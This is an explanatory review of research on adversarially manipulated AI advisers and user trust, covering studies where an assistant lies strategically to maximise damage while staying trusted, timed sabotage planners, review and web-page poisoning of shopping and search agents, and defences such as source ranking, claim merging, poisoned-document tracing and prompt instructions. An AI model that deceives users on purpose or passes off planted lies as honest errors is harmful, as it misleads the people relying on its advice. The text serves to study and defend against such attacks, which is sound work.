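The experiment's design probably made timing look less important than it is. People tend to be confident on half of the first 16 tasks, so random attacks hit about 2.5 of those tasks on average. The experiment therefore compared five attacks on confident tasks with two or three, rather than with none.

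A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no unattacked control group. Every participant saw five sabotaged answers, so the experiment compares two attack timings and can't measure how much the attack itself reduced trust.

Lu and colleagues also varied how wrong the sabotaged answer was, showing some participants a random wrong bird and others the category least similar to the photograph. This made no significant difference, which is surprising if conspicuous mistakes drive people away. The researchers suspect that the classifier's measure of similarity doesn't match human perception, so the answers meant to look absurd may not have looked any worse than the random ones.

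### Deciding whether an attack is worth its cost

Each attack takes effort and risks exposing the adversary. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a program that decides, one task at a time, whether to attack. It needs an estimate of the user's current trust, which it can't observe, and it gets this from a hidden Markov model. In such a model, an unseen state changes from step to step and affects something visible. Here the state is the user's level of trust, and the visible part is whether the user accepts or rejects the AI's answer. The model consists of two sets of probabilities:

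P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

P(dₜ | zₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The first gives the chance that trust moves from its previous level, zₜ₋₁, to a new level, zₜ. The second gives the chance that the user accepts or rejects the recommendation (dₜ) at that level of trust. Both depend on whether the user is confident about the task (sₜ) and whether the adversary attacks it (aₜ). After each decision, the program revises its estimate of the user's trust. For instance, if the user unexpectedly rejects a recommendation on an easy, unattacked task, the program raises its estimate of the chance that trust is low.

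The adversary's payoff is

U = w_a × N_accept + w_r × N_reject − c × N_attack

where the N terms count accepted answers, rejected answers and attacks, c is the cost of one attack, and w_a and w_r are what an acceptance and a rejection are worth. In the simulations, an acceptance was worth nothing and a rejection 0.5, while the cost ranged from 0 to 0.3. The program looked up to two tasks ahead and attacked if that raised the expected payoff.

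One of the simulations shows why it helps to know the user. It assumed two types of people, with these chances of accepting the AI's answer:

| Task | Willing user | Sceptical user |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, no attack | 90% | 40% |
| Confident, attack | 20% | 30% |
| Unsure, no attack | 80% | 20% |
| Unsure, attack | 60% | 10% |

Suppose an attack costs 0.2. On a task where the user is confident, an attack makes a willing user 70 points more likely to reject the answer, which is worth 0.35. With a sceptic the increase is only 10 points, worth 0.05, because sceptics reject most answers anyway. If p is the probability that the user is willing, the attack pays when

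0.35p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.2

which means p must be above 0.5. An adversary who starts at exactly 0.5 can settle the question by waiting. If the user accepts one unattacked answer on a confident task, p rises to 0.69, and if the user rejects it, p falls to 0.14. On tasks where the user is unsure, an attack is worth at most 0.10, so at this cost it never pays.

When the cost of attacking was moderate, the program earned more than every simpler strategy, including attacking all tasks where people were confident. It did about as well as attacking every task when the cost was low, and about as well as never attacking when the cost was very high.

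These results all come from simulated users. In the other simulation, Lu and colleagues based the users' behaviour on the first 16 tasks of the bird experiment, which makes the users more realistic. But they generated those users from the same kind of model that the adversary then fitted to them, and real people are unlikely to fit that model as well.

The payoff is also a poor measure of what the rival wants. It counts every rejection, even when a user correctly rejects a sabotaged answer, such as one that calls a gull a sparrow. In the simulation with two types of user, nothing carries over from one task to the next, so the entire gain from an attack comes from these correct rejections. Counting only rejections of right answers would measure the harm better. Attacks would then raise the payoff only by making users distrust later answers, and the program might choose very different times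 to attack.

The program also needs access to each decision to accept or reject. An adversary who has broken into the agent's platform could get that access, but a rival with a website usually couldn't.

### Lying while staying trusted

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem closer to the fund promoter's. An adversarial AI assistant played a trivia game with 25 teams of three people and had to do as much damage as possible before each team stopped listening to it.

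The 2025 preprint describes the game. In each of 25 rounds, the team chose a difficulty level, and the players, all university students, answered the question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question by chat, and divided "influence points" among the four members according to whose answer they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it had given to members who were right:

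Score = Σ A(i, j) × p(j), summed over players i and members j

Here A(i, j) is the share of points that player i gives to member j, and p(j) is 1 if that member is right and 0 if not. Teams therefore score higher when players give more points to members who are right, so the points measure how much each player relies on each member. The players learned the right answer at the end of the round.

For the first 10 rounds, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In each of the remaining 15, it chose whether to lie after the players had answered, when it knew which of them were right. If it lied and the most accurate player so far was wrong, it gave that player's answer, so the team had little reason to single out the assistant for the mistake.

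To choose when to lie, the assistant predicted how the team would divide its points after each possible sequence of truths and lies, then planned the sequence it expected to harm the team most. One version predicted this with a formula for trust, and the other with a small neural network trained on data from earlier games.

| Assistant's model of trust | Teams | Fall in team score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
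| Formula | 12 | 15% | p = 0.12 |
| Neural network | 13 | 24% | p < 0.01 |

*Last 15 rounds compared with the first 10.*

These figures come from Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, a third-party summary of the final paper. The difference between the two versions was significant (p < 0.05), but the fall seen with the formula-based assistant could be due to chance.

The neural network's attack did more damage and also lost the assistant trust faster. The points that teams gave to the assistant's answer declined steadily under this attack (p < 0.001) but only weakly under the other. The assistant could use up the teams' trust because the game ended after round 25, and any trust left then was of no use to it. A promoter who hopes to mislead savers for years would have to lie more sparingly. Papernotes adds that during the honest rounds teams came to trust the assistant more and their best human player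 less, which gave the assistant trust to exploit later.

The experiment doesn't establish that the timing of the attack caused the damage. Every team's assistant became hostile after round 10, so the only comparison is between a team's early rounds and its late ones. Harder questions don't seem to explain the damage. The preprint breaks down 375 questions, enough for 15 of the 25 teams, and the mix of easy and hard ones barely changed, while overall accuracy went from 42% to 45%.

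But each time the assistant lies, it also takes a right answer away from the team. Suppose the players are right 42% of the time and always split their points equally among the four members. An assistant whose accuracy drops from 75% to 27% would then cut their score by 24%, even without a model of trust. To isolate the effect of timing, we would need teams whose assistant told the same number of lies at random moments. The gap between the two versions is the best evidence that prediction helps, provided the better one didn't lie more often.

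Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games with language models dividing the points in place of the people. The models saw the answers, the chat and everyone's record, but not the questions. They were told that a teammate might be malicious, yet all four models, which are now old and include GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored significantly lower in the attacked rounds. The two reasoning models' scores fell most. The researchers suggest that a chain of reasoning magnifies an early error, but they also note that these models started with the highest scores and so had further to fall.

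### Why a failure costs more than a success earns

The formula-based assistant relied on a model of trust that Guo and Yang proposed in 2021 for one person working with one machine. In the version that the preprint gives, a person's trust t is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1:

t ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

The person has seen n_s successes and n_f failures, and w_s and w_f are the weights they give to each. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so

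average trust = (1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f)

According to Papernotes, the final paper replaces the random draw with a single value worked out from the same counts.

Suppose a saver gives failures twice the weight of successes (w_s = 1, w_f = 2) and has seen the agent give eight right recommendations and two wrong ones. Her mean trust is then 9/14, or about 0.64.

| What happens next | Distribution | Average trust |
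|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beta(9, 5) | 0.64 |
| One right | Beta(10, 5) | 0.67 |
| One wrong | Beta(9, 7) | 0.56 |
| One wrong, then four right | Beta(13, 7) | 0.65 |
| Five wrong | Beta(9, 15) | 0.38 |
| Five wrong, then 18 right | Beta(27, 15) | 0.64 |

*Illustrative figures for a saver who has already seen eight right recommendations and two wrong ones.*

One more failure lowers the user's trust by 0.08, while one more success raises it by less than 0.03. About four right recommendations make up for a wrong one, so a promoter could mislead her in roughly one recommendation out of five without lowering her trust overall.

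The longer an agent's record, the less trust it loses with each bad recommendation. After 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, one more failure would lower a user's trust only from 0.66 to 0.65. If people's trust works like this, a promoter gains more by manipulating an established agent than by launching a dishonest new one. A rival trying to damage an established agent's reputation would struggle, because a few errors would hardly lower people's trust in an agent they have used for years.

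It is unclear whether people's trust works like this. In the preprint, the formula was less accurate than assuming equal shares at predicting how players would divide their points, but slightly more accurate at predicting the total score. According to Papernotes, the revised formula is more accurate than assuming equal shares, and the abstract of the final *Learning to Lie* describes it as not "too far behind" the neural network.

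The network used the average record over the last five rounds, but its errors hardly changed when the researchers varied this window from 0 to 24 rounds, so its success doesn't show that a long memory of past answers matters. It also received information about who was right in the current round, as a proxy for how confident each member was, and this information may explain most of the network's success.

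The formula also treats every failure alike. The bird experiment suggests that an error reduces trust more when it concerns something people are sure about. Musaffar and colleagues likewise suspect that teams lost much of their trust when the assistant got an easy question wrong. A better model would have a larger w_f for easy questions than for hard ones. A rival and a promoter would exploit this difference in opposite ways.

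### Why sabotage looks like incompetence

Users who lose trust in a manipulated agent usually have no reason to suspect tampering. In the bird experiment, participants who saw attacks on confident tasks tended to rate the classifier as less competent, less reliable and harder to understand than participants who saw random attacks did. These are complaints about a bad product, but the survey asked only about such qualities, so participants who suspected tampering had no obvious way to report it.

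It can be reasonable for users to blame bad recommendations on the agent's incompetence rather than on an attack. Suppose an agent is wrong 25% of the time normally and 50% of the time when sabotaged, and a user starts out thinking there is a 1% chance of sabotage. If four of the next six recommendations are wrong, the odds of sabotage rise about sevenfold, since each wrong one doubles them and each right one cuts them by a third. The chance of sabotage is then still only 7%. Ordinary errors are so much more common than attacks that even a careful user will usually attribute them to incompetence. HAT-Lab's participants, few of whom noticed anything wrong, had less evidence than the user in this example.

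She is right to stop relying on the agent either way while the attack continues, but the mistake matters once the attack ends. If she thinks the agent is incompetent, she has no reason to rely on it again when she hears that its operator has repaired a data feed.

Identifying the source of a bad result is even harder when several agents or data sources contribute to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game. Each of the 26 players commanded five aircraft and played six games, making up to seven decisions in each. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's own carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Players saw the effect of each decision only later, mixed with the effects of the others.

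The defence adviser was the main source of bad advice. It recommended sending several defenders as soon as enemy aircraft arrived, but players scored higher when they sent defenders late and gradually. The timing of the attack on the enemy's carrier mattered much less. After a bad game, players should therefore have changed how they defended.

Many of them changed their attack instead. Among players who kept the same defence strategy from one game to the next, those who had attacked early, as the other adviser recommended, often switched to a late attack after a bad game and were less likely to do so after a good one (p = 0.002 for the pattern as a whole). Players' overall strategies also became more cautious after heavy losses than after heavy wins (p = 0.043), which moved them away from the late, gradual defence that would have helped. After milder losses and wins, the difference was not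 significant (p = 0.135).

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser, but they inferred this from what the players did. They also suggest that players may have felt short of defenders and kept aircraft in reserve, without forming any opinion of the adviser who had told them to attack early. The advisers in the study were imperfect, but nobody had sabotaged them.

Still, a saver whose agent combines a price feed, a news service and a risk model faces a similar problem, because she sees only what happened to her savings. A rival could corrupt a price feed that the agent shares with other services so that users blame the agent. The operator could also misread the evidence and replace the language model while the feed keeps supplying false prices.

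Users might also blame people for an assistant's lies. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that when their assistant sided with the best player in order to lie, it may have weakened that player's standing with the team. Their data are inconclusive, because the points given to the best player's answer drifted down under one version of the attack and up under the other, and both trends were weak.

### Trust after an error and after a choice

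Most research on repairing trust in machines concerns errors and technical failures. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared an error with a deliberate decision that had the same bad result. Participants in a simulated military mission followed a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that warned them of danger. They then ran into a hazard that the partner had not warned them about. The partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

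The researchers repeatedly measured three parts of trustworthiness: ability (the skill to do the job), benevolence (concern for the other person's welfare) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). Explaining the partner's action as an error repaired all three. Explaining it as a choice repaired only ability, and participants continued to see the partner as less benevolent and less principled. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

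The second result makes sense because a partner that knowingly accepted the risk was able to detect it, so its skill isn't in doubt, but it might do the same again. An agent that recommended an expensive fund because it misread a fee table is like the partner that missed the threat. If it recommended the fund because someone had told it to favour the fund's owner, the advice served someone else's interest, and an explanation that restored the saver's faith in the agent's competence would not address that concern.

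How people classify a compromised agent is unclear, because manipulation doesn't fit either category. The agent that relied on a false risk score didn't choose to act against the saver, but the adversary who supplied the score did. An operator could truthfully say that the agent failed to detect false data or that an adversary took control of its advice. If Kox's results apply here, the first description would repair more trust, which gives operators an incentive to prefer it.

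An adversary could also use the first description. An agent still under a promoter's control could pass off a discovered lie as an honest error, apologise, and win back the saver's trust in time for the next lie. Kox and colleagues' experiment had no adversary, so the partner's explanation was never a further deception. The outcome they measured was how trustworthy people thought the partner was, and people can regain a good opinion of an adviser without following its advice again, or follow its advice again while they still have doubts.

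Other advice on what to say after a violation is inconsistent. Kox and colleagues cite studies in which apologies worked better after failures of ability and denials worked better after failures of integrity, and another study that found the reverse. Regardless, denying a real compromise would mean lying to users, who may later read about it in the news.

### What happens after the attack ends

Neither attack experiment tracked trust over time after the attacks ended. The bird experiment treated the 10 clean tasks after the attacks as a single measurement, so it's unclear whether reliance was still falling or already recovering by the last task. *Learning to Lie* had no clean rounds after the attack.

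The Beta model at least gives an idea of how slow recovery could be. If the saver in the example sees five wrong recommendations, her trust falls from 0.64 to 0.38, and she needs 18 right ones in a row to restore it. A trivia player could see that many in an afternoon, but a saver who chooses one fund a year, and learns only years later whether it was a good choice, may never see them. If she has stopped using the agent, she sees none, and her trust does not recover. Once the agent is sound again, this wariness makes users' decisions less accurate, by 10 points in the earlier worked example.

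A credible account of the attack could restore her trust much faster. If the operator could tell her which five recommendations the adversary had altered, and convince her that the cause was gone, she could disregard them and return to 0.64 at once. The operator would need to know exactly when the attack began and which answers it affected, and she would need to believe someone whose system had just failed her. She might also reasonably decide that an agent vulnerable to one attack is vulnerable to another, in which case her trust should not fully recover.

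To test whether trust recovers, researchers would have to compromise an agent, repair it, tell some users what had happened, and then mix right and wrong advice to see which they follow. Ideally, users would go back to accepting right advice while still rejecting more of the wrong advice than they did before the attack. If they went back to following everything, they would be as exposed as before. A US Army-funded project on compromised AI teammates, begun in 2025, may supply some of this evidence. But soldiers who train with an AI teammate and debrief afterwards would learn about its failures much sooner than savers do, so their trust could recover at a very different pace.

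## Defences and what they cost

An operator can defend an advisory agent by controlling which sources it reads, changing how it weighs them, checking its recommendation, or helping the user judge the advice. Each of these defences can also discard honest evidence, block a sound recommendation, or make users wary of good advice.

### Demoting suspicious pages

Blocking user-written sites does not block a fund promoter's own website. A search system could instead demote pages that look manipulated. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence, GEO Defender, against generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI search systems cite them more. The rewritten pages keep the facts of the originals, so fact-checking does not catch them. A perplexity filter barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 50.3%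 to 50.0%.

GEO Defender has two parts. The first is a small ranking model that learns from 36 examples to place the original page, and another relevant page, above the rewritten one. The second is a list of written lessons that tells the answering model which sources to rely on. Another model compiled the list by comparing successful and failed defences. Across five models and 616 test cases, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell to 6.2%.

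| Defence on GPT-5.5 | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of the other pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Plain instruction to scrutinise sources | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Written lessons only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Ranking model only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| GEO Defender (both parts) | 5.0% | 86.7% |

*The last column compares the use of unmanipulated pages with their use when no page is manipulated.*

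The plain instruction made GPT-5.5 use less evidence of every kind. The ranking model did far better. Adding the lessons to it increased protection by another five points but reduced the use of honest evidence by 12 points.

The last column leaves out another loss, the harm to accurate pages. An attack counts as successful whenever an answer uses the rewritten page, even though the page is accurate and some answers would have used the original too. A rate of 5% may therefore mean that the defence has pushed the page well below the place it deserves. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent but not in mechanism, and a ranking model can't detect intent. A small fund company that adds accurate statistics to its page could disappear from the answers. *GuardAgent* (2026), which describes a detector of adversarial promotions, similarly warns that false positives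 may harm legitimate providers.

### ANTIDOTE: wider searches and merged claims

*ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) widens the agent's search and then removes the advantage of repetition, without judging whether a page is malicious. Operators can add its two modules, Forage and Sieve, to an existing shopping agent.

Forage starts with an ordinary search that returns up to ten products. It lists their features and finds the combination that dominates the results. Each product i gets a score h(i) from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches that combination, and each feature v gets an exposure score:

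E(v) = Σ h(i), summed over the products i that have feature v

A low score means the feature is rare or appears mainly on unusual products. Forage passes the ten features with the lowest scores to a language model, which picks one that makes sense as a search term. Forage adds this term to the original query and searches again. After four rounds, the agent has up to 50 products to choose from. If a saver's search for cheap funds returned mostly American technology funds, for example, Forage might next search for cheap funds that hold government bonds.

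Forage's results covered 24% of the features in a product category, compared with 16% for the same number of searches with random added terms. This could help a saver when one promoter has filled the search results. But Hou and colleagues treat narrow results as a quality problem and did not test Forage against an adversary. More searching can also bring in more unreliable pages.

Sieve deals with the reviews attached to each product. A language model splits them into claims, each with an attribute, an observation about it, and a positive or negative sign. It discards general praise such as "best purchase ever", which says nothing about the product. It then gives claims with the same meaning the same label and records only whether each one occurs:

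x(a, d, s) = 1 if at least one review makes the claim, and 0 otherwise

Each record lists an attribute (a), the aspect of it that a claim describes (d), and whether the claim is positive or negative (s). Forty reviews praising a fund's quick withdrawals therefore count the same as one. Positive and negative claims stay separate, so a complaint remains visible however many reviewers disagree with it. The model that ranks the products receives these records instead of the reviews.

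To test this, the team collected 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. In each of 20 categories, they took the product that the model ranked last and added text to its reviews. When they added general praise to every review, the product rose two places with the full defence. Without the merging step, it rose 13 places on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Qwen3.5. Praise written by a model that knew how Sieve works raised the product five and seven places against the full defence.

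Invented claims about specific attributes were harder to stop.

| Reviews with an invented claim | GPT-5.5, no defence | GPT-5.5, Sieve | Qwen3.5, no defence | Qwen3.5, Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

*Places gained by the product that the model had ranked last.*

The lists averaged about 52 products, so a rise of 40 places takes a product from the bottom to about 12th, while a rise of 14 leaves it at about 38th. A product that starts in the middle of the list would need to gain fewer places to rank near the top. Sieve removed nearly all the benefit of heavy repetition. It helped much less when only a fifth of the reviews contained a false claim, because a false claim needs to appear only once to enter the record and Sieve does not check whether claims are true.

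Merging might similarly weaken the attack in SearchGEO, where three forged web sources succeeded about twice as often as one, but it would not make a single forged source less successful.

A defence that ignores repetition also ignores honest repetition. If 300 customers report slow withdrawals and one reports fast ones, the record contains one claim of each kind. A rival could exploit this by planting a single false complaint about a well-liked fund.

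In ordinary use, the loss seems small. On Taobao with GPT-5.5, the share of recommended products that suited the user rose from 56.0% to 57.1% with Sieve alone and 58.2% with both modules. However, an AI model judged suitability for 100 invented shoppers, so real shoppers might disagree. The full defence more than doubled the text the models processed, from about 87,000 to 197,000 tokens (word fragments), and raised the waiting time from 20 to 34 seconds.

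### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some poisoned documents will get past any filter, and the operator then has to find them. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a method that starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It ranks the documents in the collection by similarity to the question and gives them to the language model five at a time. It stops when the share of groups that reproduce the wrong answer falls to half. For instance, if the first five documents reproduce it and the next five don't, the search ends with ten suspects.

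RAGOrigin scores each suspect document on its similarity to the question according to the search system, how well a small language model can predict the question from the document, and how probable the document makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the documents into two clusters. It marks the cluster with the higher average as poisoned.

In tests with nine attacks on five collections, RAGOrigin missed almost no poisoned documents and wrongly marked at most 3% of the harmless documents among the suspects. Removing the marked documents cut the attacks' success rate from 69–100% to at most 1%. Each trace took about two seconds on a powerful server and cost less than a tenth of a cent. An older tool, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge the documents directly. It missed up to 87% of poisoned documents in some attacks, apparently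 because the planted instructions misled the judging model too.

RAGOrigin depends on somebody noticing the error, which few HAT-Lab participants did. It also always produces a "poisoned" cluster, even if the model made the mistake on its own, so the operator must first establish that poisoning caused the error, or the agent will lose accurate documents. Zhang and colleagues assume that users report honestly, but a rival could report correct answers as wrong to get good documents removed.

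The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for planted answers before anyone complains, which would be better for savers. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that logs every run and, after an alarm, replays the log to find the passage responsible. Logs like these could also identify other savers who received advice based on the same document. The operator would need that information to give them a credible account of the attack. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes other tools that trace errors to passages or documents. Removing documents would not remove a backdoor, because a backdoor is in the model's weights.

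### Changing how the agent weighs evidence

Developers can also tell the agent to treat its sources more critically. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five such instructions on 600 shopping questions. In each test, one seller's page promoted a product that broke one of the user's requirements or was worse than an alternative. The other sources were truthful.

| Instruction to the agent | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
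|---|---|---|---|
| None, honest seller's page | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| None, manipulated page | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore commands found in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Give reasons and citations | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Compare claims across all sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| List evidence for and against before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

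*Share of answers with the flawed product in the top three. The last six rows average eight realistic attacks.*

Instructing the agent to list the evidence before ranking helped most, but the flawed product still appeared far more often than it did with an honest page. The instruction works by revealing contradictions between sources. It would reveal few if every source repeated the false claim, or if the agent had only one source for a fund's risk score.

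Ignoring embedded commands made little difference because most of these attacks altered the evidence instead. Asking for reasons and citations made two of the three models recommend the flawed product more often. It reduced the attack's success on Gemma, but the share of answers with a best-matching product in the top three fell from 68% to 50%. Listing the evidence raised that share on Gemma and Qwen but lowered it on Devstral, from 48% to 43%.

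The models sometimes identified a product's flaw and recommended the product anyway. Gemma placed the flawed product in its top three in 59% of cases where it identified the flaw, compared with 93% where it did not. The financial agents made the same error when they flagged false risk scores and still used them. None of these instructions targets a backdoor, and DASH's bait tasks would probably miss one.

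### Checking the recommendation with a separate program

If a model can recognise a flaw and ignore it, ordinary software should have the power to block a recommendation. *PCN-Rec* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) describes a film recommender that works this way. It is designed to comply with a platform's rules, such as including enough lesser-known films and enough genres, and was not tested against an adversary.

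A conventional recommender first picks 80 candidate films. One language-model agent argues for films the user will like, and another argues for films that satisfy the rules. A third model then produces a list and a certificate of how the list meets each rule. A fixed program ignores the arguments and recalculates from the films' data whether the list meets every rule. If it doesn't, the program builds a list that does and checks the new list too.

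For 551 of the 943 users, the 80 candidates contained at least one list that met the rules. PCN-Rec produced a compliant list for all but eight of them (98.55%). Its NDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the first ten items, was 0.403, compared with 0.424 for a single model working without checks. Most of this loss looks avoidable, because a simple reference program that chose the most relevant films within the same rules scored 0.426. The bigger drawback is that for the other 392 users, whose candidates contained no compliant list, the system has to widen its search, relax a rule or recommend nothing.

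A saver's version could be very short:

accept the list only if risk(f) ≤ her limit and fee(f) ≤ her maximum, for every fund f on it

A program that checks each fund against an investor's requirements would reject an unsuitable fund whether an injected instruction, a persuasive article or a backdoor had put it on the list, because the program reads none of the text. It would not reject a promoted fund that meets the requirements but is worse than another. If the investor's maximum fee is 0.5%, a fund charging 0.49% passes even when an identical one charges 0.1%.

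The check also fails if it reads the same altered data as the agent. The attack on stock-picking agents inverted risk scores, so a fund with a true score of 4 would appear as a 2 and pass a limit of 2, while a fund with a true score of 1 would appear as a 5 and fail. Even if the agent resisted the false scores and recommended the safe fund, a program with automatic repair would reject it and substitute the risky one. Dixit and Dixit warn that incorrect data can cause both false acceptances and false rejections.

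The program therefore needs risk scores and fees from a supplier that the adversary doesn't control, and the saver's limit from somewhere other than the agent's memory. Using a second supplier means that the program will hold back some lists even when nobody is attacking. If two honest suppliers disagree about 2% of funds, and the program holds back any list with a disagreement, that will affect nearly 10% of five-fund lists (1 − 0.98⁵).

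### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

Some manipulated recommendations will pass every automatic check, leaving the saver to judge them herself. In *Adjust for Trust*, first posted in 2025, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to improve this kind of judgement. When a participant's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added a short explanation supporting its next answer. When the rating was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

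Supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance (the overreliance rate plus the underreliance rate) by 9% to 38% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. Counter-explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The headline figures of 38% and 20% come from different experiments. All these figures cover only the moments the measures targeted, when trust was very low or very high, and only problems where the person had initially disagreed with the AI. Across all disagreements, the gains from counter-explanations were smaller.

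The effects of these interventions depended on when they were used. Showing supporting explanations on every problem lowered the doctors' accuracy, perhaps because they saw many explanations of wrong answers. A forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message claiming the AI was thinking had little effect when trust was low.

The experiments did not include an adversary, who could use the method against the user. If a saver became suspicious of a manipulated agent, the agent would respond with more arguments for the fund it was promoting, just when her suspicion was protecting her. An adversary who controls the agent's text could also weaken the counter-explanations. A pause is harder to manipulate because it contains no argument, but it gives her nothing new to check.

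The method also requires the saver to report her trust, and participants in the experiments that tested it learned the right answer each time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in four experiments that, without this feedback, an AI adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A saver without feedback may therefore still rate her agent 9 after it has misled her for a year. She would at least receive counter-explanations, but so would a saver whose agent deserved that rating.

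A permanent disclaimer needs no trust rating, but it has little effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust. Some participants took them as a sign of honesty, much as one HAT-Lab participant found the security alert reassuring. The paper also suggests that people stop noticing banners they see repeatedly.

### When most alarms are false

An alarm that appears only on suspicious advice should be harder to ignore, but its value depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose an adversary has manipulated 1% of an agent's recommendations. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations:

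| | Manipulated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Illustrative figures.*

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. A saver who sees an alarm should take it seriously because the chance of manipulation has risen from 1% to 15%, but the advice is still probably sound.

If the operator withholds all flagged advice, users end up worse off on average. The trusting user from the earlier accuracy formula decides correctly 70% of the time alone, and follows 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. Assuming for simplicity that all sound advice is right and all manipulated advice is wrong, this user is right 97% of the time with sound advice and 28% of the time with manipulated advice. Withholding the 90 manipulated recommendations produces about 38 more correct decisions, but withholding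 the 495 sound ones loses about 134. Withholding flagged advice does more good than harm only if more than about 3.4% of recommendations are manipulated, or if a manipulated decision does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

The effect on unflagged advice could be even larger. A saver would see an alarm about once in every 17 recommendations and might conclude that the agent is unreliable. If she became as wary as the user who follows only half of the correct advice, her accuracy on sound advice would fall from 97% to 85%. Over the 9,405 sound recommendations without an alarm, she would make about 1,100 fewer correct decisions. No experiment has measured whether false alarms make people this wary. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell after runs of misleading explanations and recovered after runs of ordinary ones. Frequent false alarms might interrupt that recovery.

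She might also learn to ignore the alarms, including the 90 correct ones. An adversary could encourage either reaction by planting obvious injected instructions in honest pages to set off alarms. A rival could do this to make savers abandon the agent, and a promoter could do it to teach them to ignore alarms.

Operators can avoid much of this by running a second check after each alarm, before the saver sees anything. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm 81 of the 90 manipulated recommendations and only about 25 of the 495 sound ones. About 77% of the remaining alarms are then right, and withholding the recommendations that both detectors flag adds about 27 correct decisions instead of losing 96. These figures depend on the detectors' mistakes being independent, but two language models that read the same persuasive page may well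 make the same mistake. A better second check would compare the fund's fee and risk with figures from a separate supplier.
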